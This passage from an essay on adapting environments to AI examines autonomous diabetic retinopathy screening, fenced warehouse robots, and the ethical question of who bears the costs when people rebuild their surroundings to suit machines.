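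Better photographs avoid this choice, but taking them can also inconvenience patients. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, a study of 700 patients photographed with a handheld camera, eye drops reduced the share with at least one ungradable eye from 31.0% to 11.4%. Under the American procedure, patients could wait up to 30 minutes for the drops to work, and such drops commonly blur vision for some hours. For most people this is still easier than travelling to another clinic.

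### Eye screening since the early studies

Both early studies describe systems and procedures from before 2021. By March 2026, the maker of the American system was reporting that more than 1,000 clinics used it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Google also continued its screening partnerships, and Google Research reports that patients can get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. These figures show that automated screening has become practical, but they don't include the number of patients the quality checks refuse.

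There is some direct evidence that autonomous screening improves access. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a 2026 paper, describes a randomised trial in which it raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed an eye examination to 100%. For a patient who would otherwise have had no examination, the relevant comparison is with no screening rather than with a specialist.

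Devices can still perform worse in ordinary practice than in their pivotal trials. *The Clinical Influence after Implementation of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Software* cites a primary care study in which a device detected 79.4% of cases, down from 87.2% in its original trial. The paper recommends testing such software on local data before using it.

Developers have also begun to relax the conditions their systems require. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a version of the American system for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image per eye with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. The developers improved the diagnostic software but kept essentially the same quality check. Because the developers did more of the adapting, a clinic that could not afford the original camera might be able to offer screening. Trials of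 competing products continue. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report on three prospective studies of another autonomous system with more than 1,200 patients.

National screening programmes often keep people in the process. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes an evaluation of 20,258 screenings in England that found software could replace the first human reader at an acceptable cost. Human readers would still assess every positive result and a random 10% of negative ones. In Scotland, a retrospective study found that software could reduce the share of screenings needing human grading to about 44% while detecting 96.6% of disease. Singapore already uses a partly automated system nationally.

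### Robots behind fences

In factories, the envelope is often a cage around a robot arm, which stops when someone opens the gate. Amazon has used a similar arrangement on a much larger scale in its warehouses, where wheeled robots carry shelves across a closed floor to workers at the edge. Because people are rarely in their way, the robots can follow marked routes under central control.

People sometimes have to enter the fenced area where Amazon's robots work, for example to pick up a fallen item. Amazon gave these workers a vest that signals nearby robots to slow down or stop. It later introduced Proteus, a robot that uses its own sensors to move among people. Without a fence to keep people out of its input distribution, Proteus has to detect them reliably.

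Sharing the floor with people also affects how fast robots can travel. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared covers 1.4 metres before it stops. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 1.9 metres in that time, so the robot has to react when they are about 3.3 metres apart. At 0.5 metres per second, about 0.9 metres is enough, but each delivery takes four times as long. A company that wants a shared floor therefore needs wider gaps, slower robots, or better sensors and brakes.

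Workers can still be injured when a fence keeps them away from moving robots. Someone who stands at the edge of the fenced area and lifts items from one shelf after another may work faster than before and strain a shoulder. A count of collisions would leave out that injury, much as a count of correct diagnoses leaves out the day of work a patient loses.

### Who bears the cost

The main objection to envelopment is that it shifts work and inconvenience to people who may gain little from the machine. The Thai patients made extra trips because the system could not use photographs taken in the clinics' ordinary conditions. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) argues that the developers could have avoided such problems by drawing on what nurses and patients knew about the clinics.

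Floridi shares part of this concern. In a 2013 lecture, *Enveloping the World How Reality Is Becoming AI Friendly*, he called for designs that reduce the burden on people of adapting to machines. Robbins gives the example of a government that spends its road budget on equipment for driverless cars, leaving people who cannot afford such cars with crumbling roads. In the Syndicate symposium, Alessandro Blasimme asks how far people become means rather than ends when they rebuild the world for AI.

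One reply is that people have long accepted such arrangements. Railways fence off their tracks and make drivers wait at level crossings. Lifts run in closed shafts, and passengers can do little except choose a floor. Few people would prefer a train that steered through crowds or a lift without doors. The restrictions made these machines safe and cheap enough to be useful long before anyone could build a more adaptable version.

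This is a good reply to the claim that adapting to machines is always degrading, but it does not justify every way of dividing the burdens. A lift passenger gives up very little and gets a ride in return. A driver at a level crossing may get nothing from the train, but the wait is usually short. A patient who loses a day's wages because of a dark photograph gives up much more, and may be one of the people the screening programme most needs to reach.

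Comparisons also have to include the inconvenience patients faced before the machine. Thai patients could wait ten weeks for a result, and many Americans with diabetes had no regular eye examination. An automated system that refuses some patients can still leave most of them better off. Its operator can use part of the savings to help the rest, for example by paying for specialists to review rejected images or for transport to another clinic.

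Contracts can also shift some costs back to the developer. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the developer of the first authorised American system, rather than the doctor, accepts liability for its diagnoses, which the paper calls exceptional. This gives the developer a financial reason to have the system refuse doubtful photographs. It has much less reason to keep refusals low unless it also has to pay for the follow-up visits.
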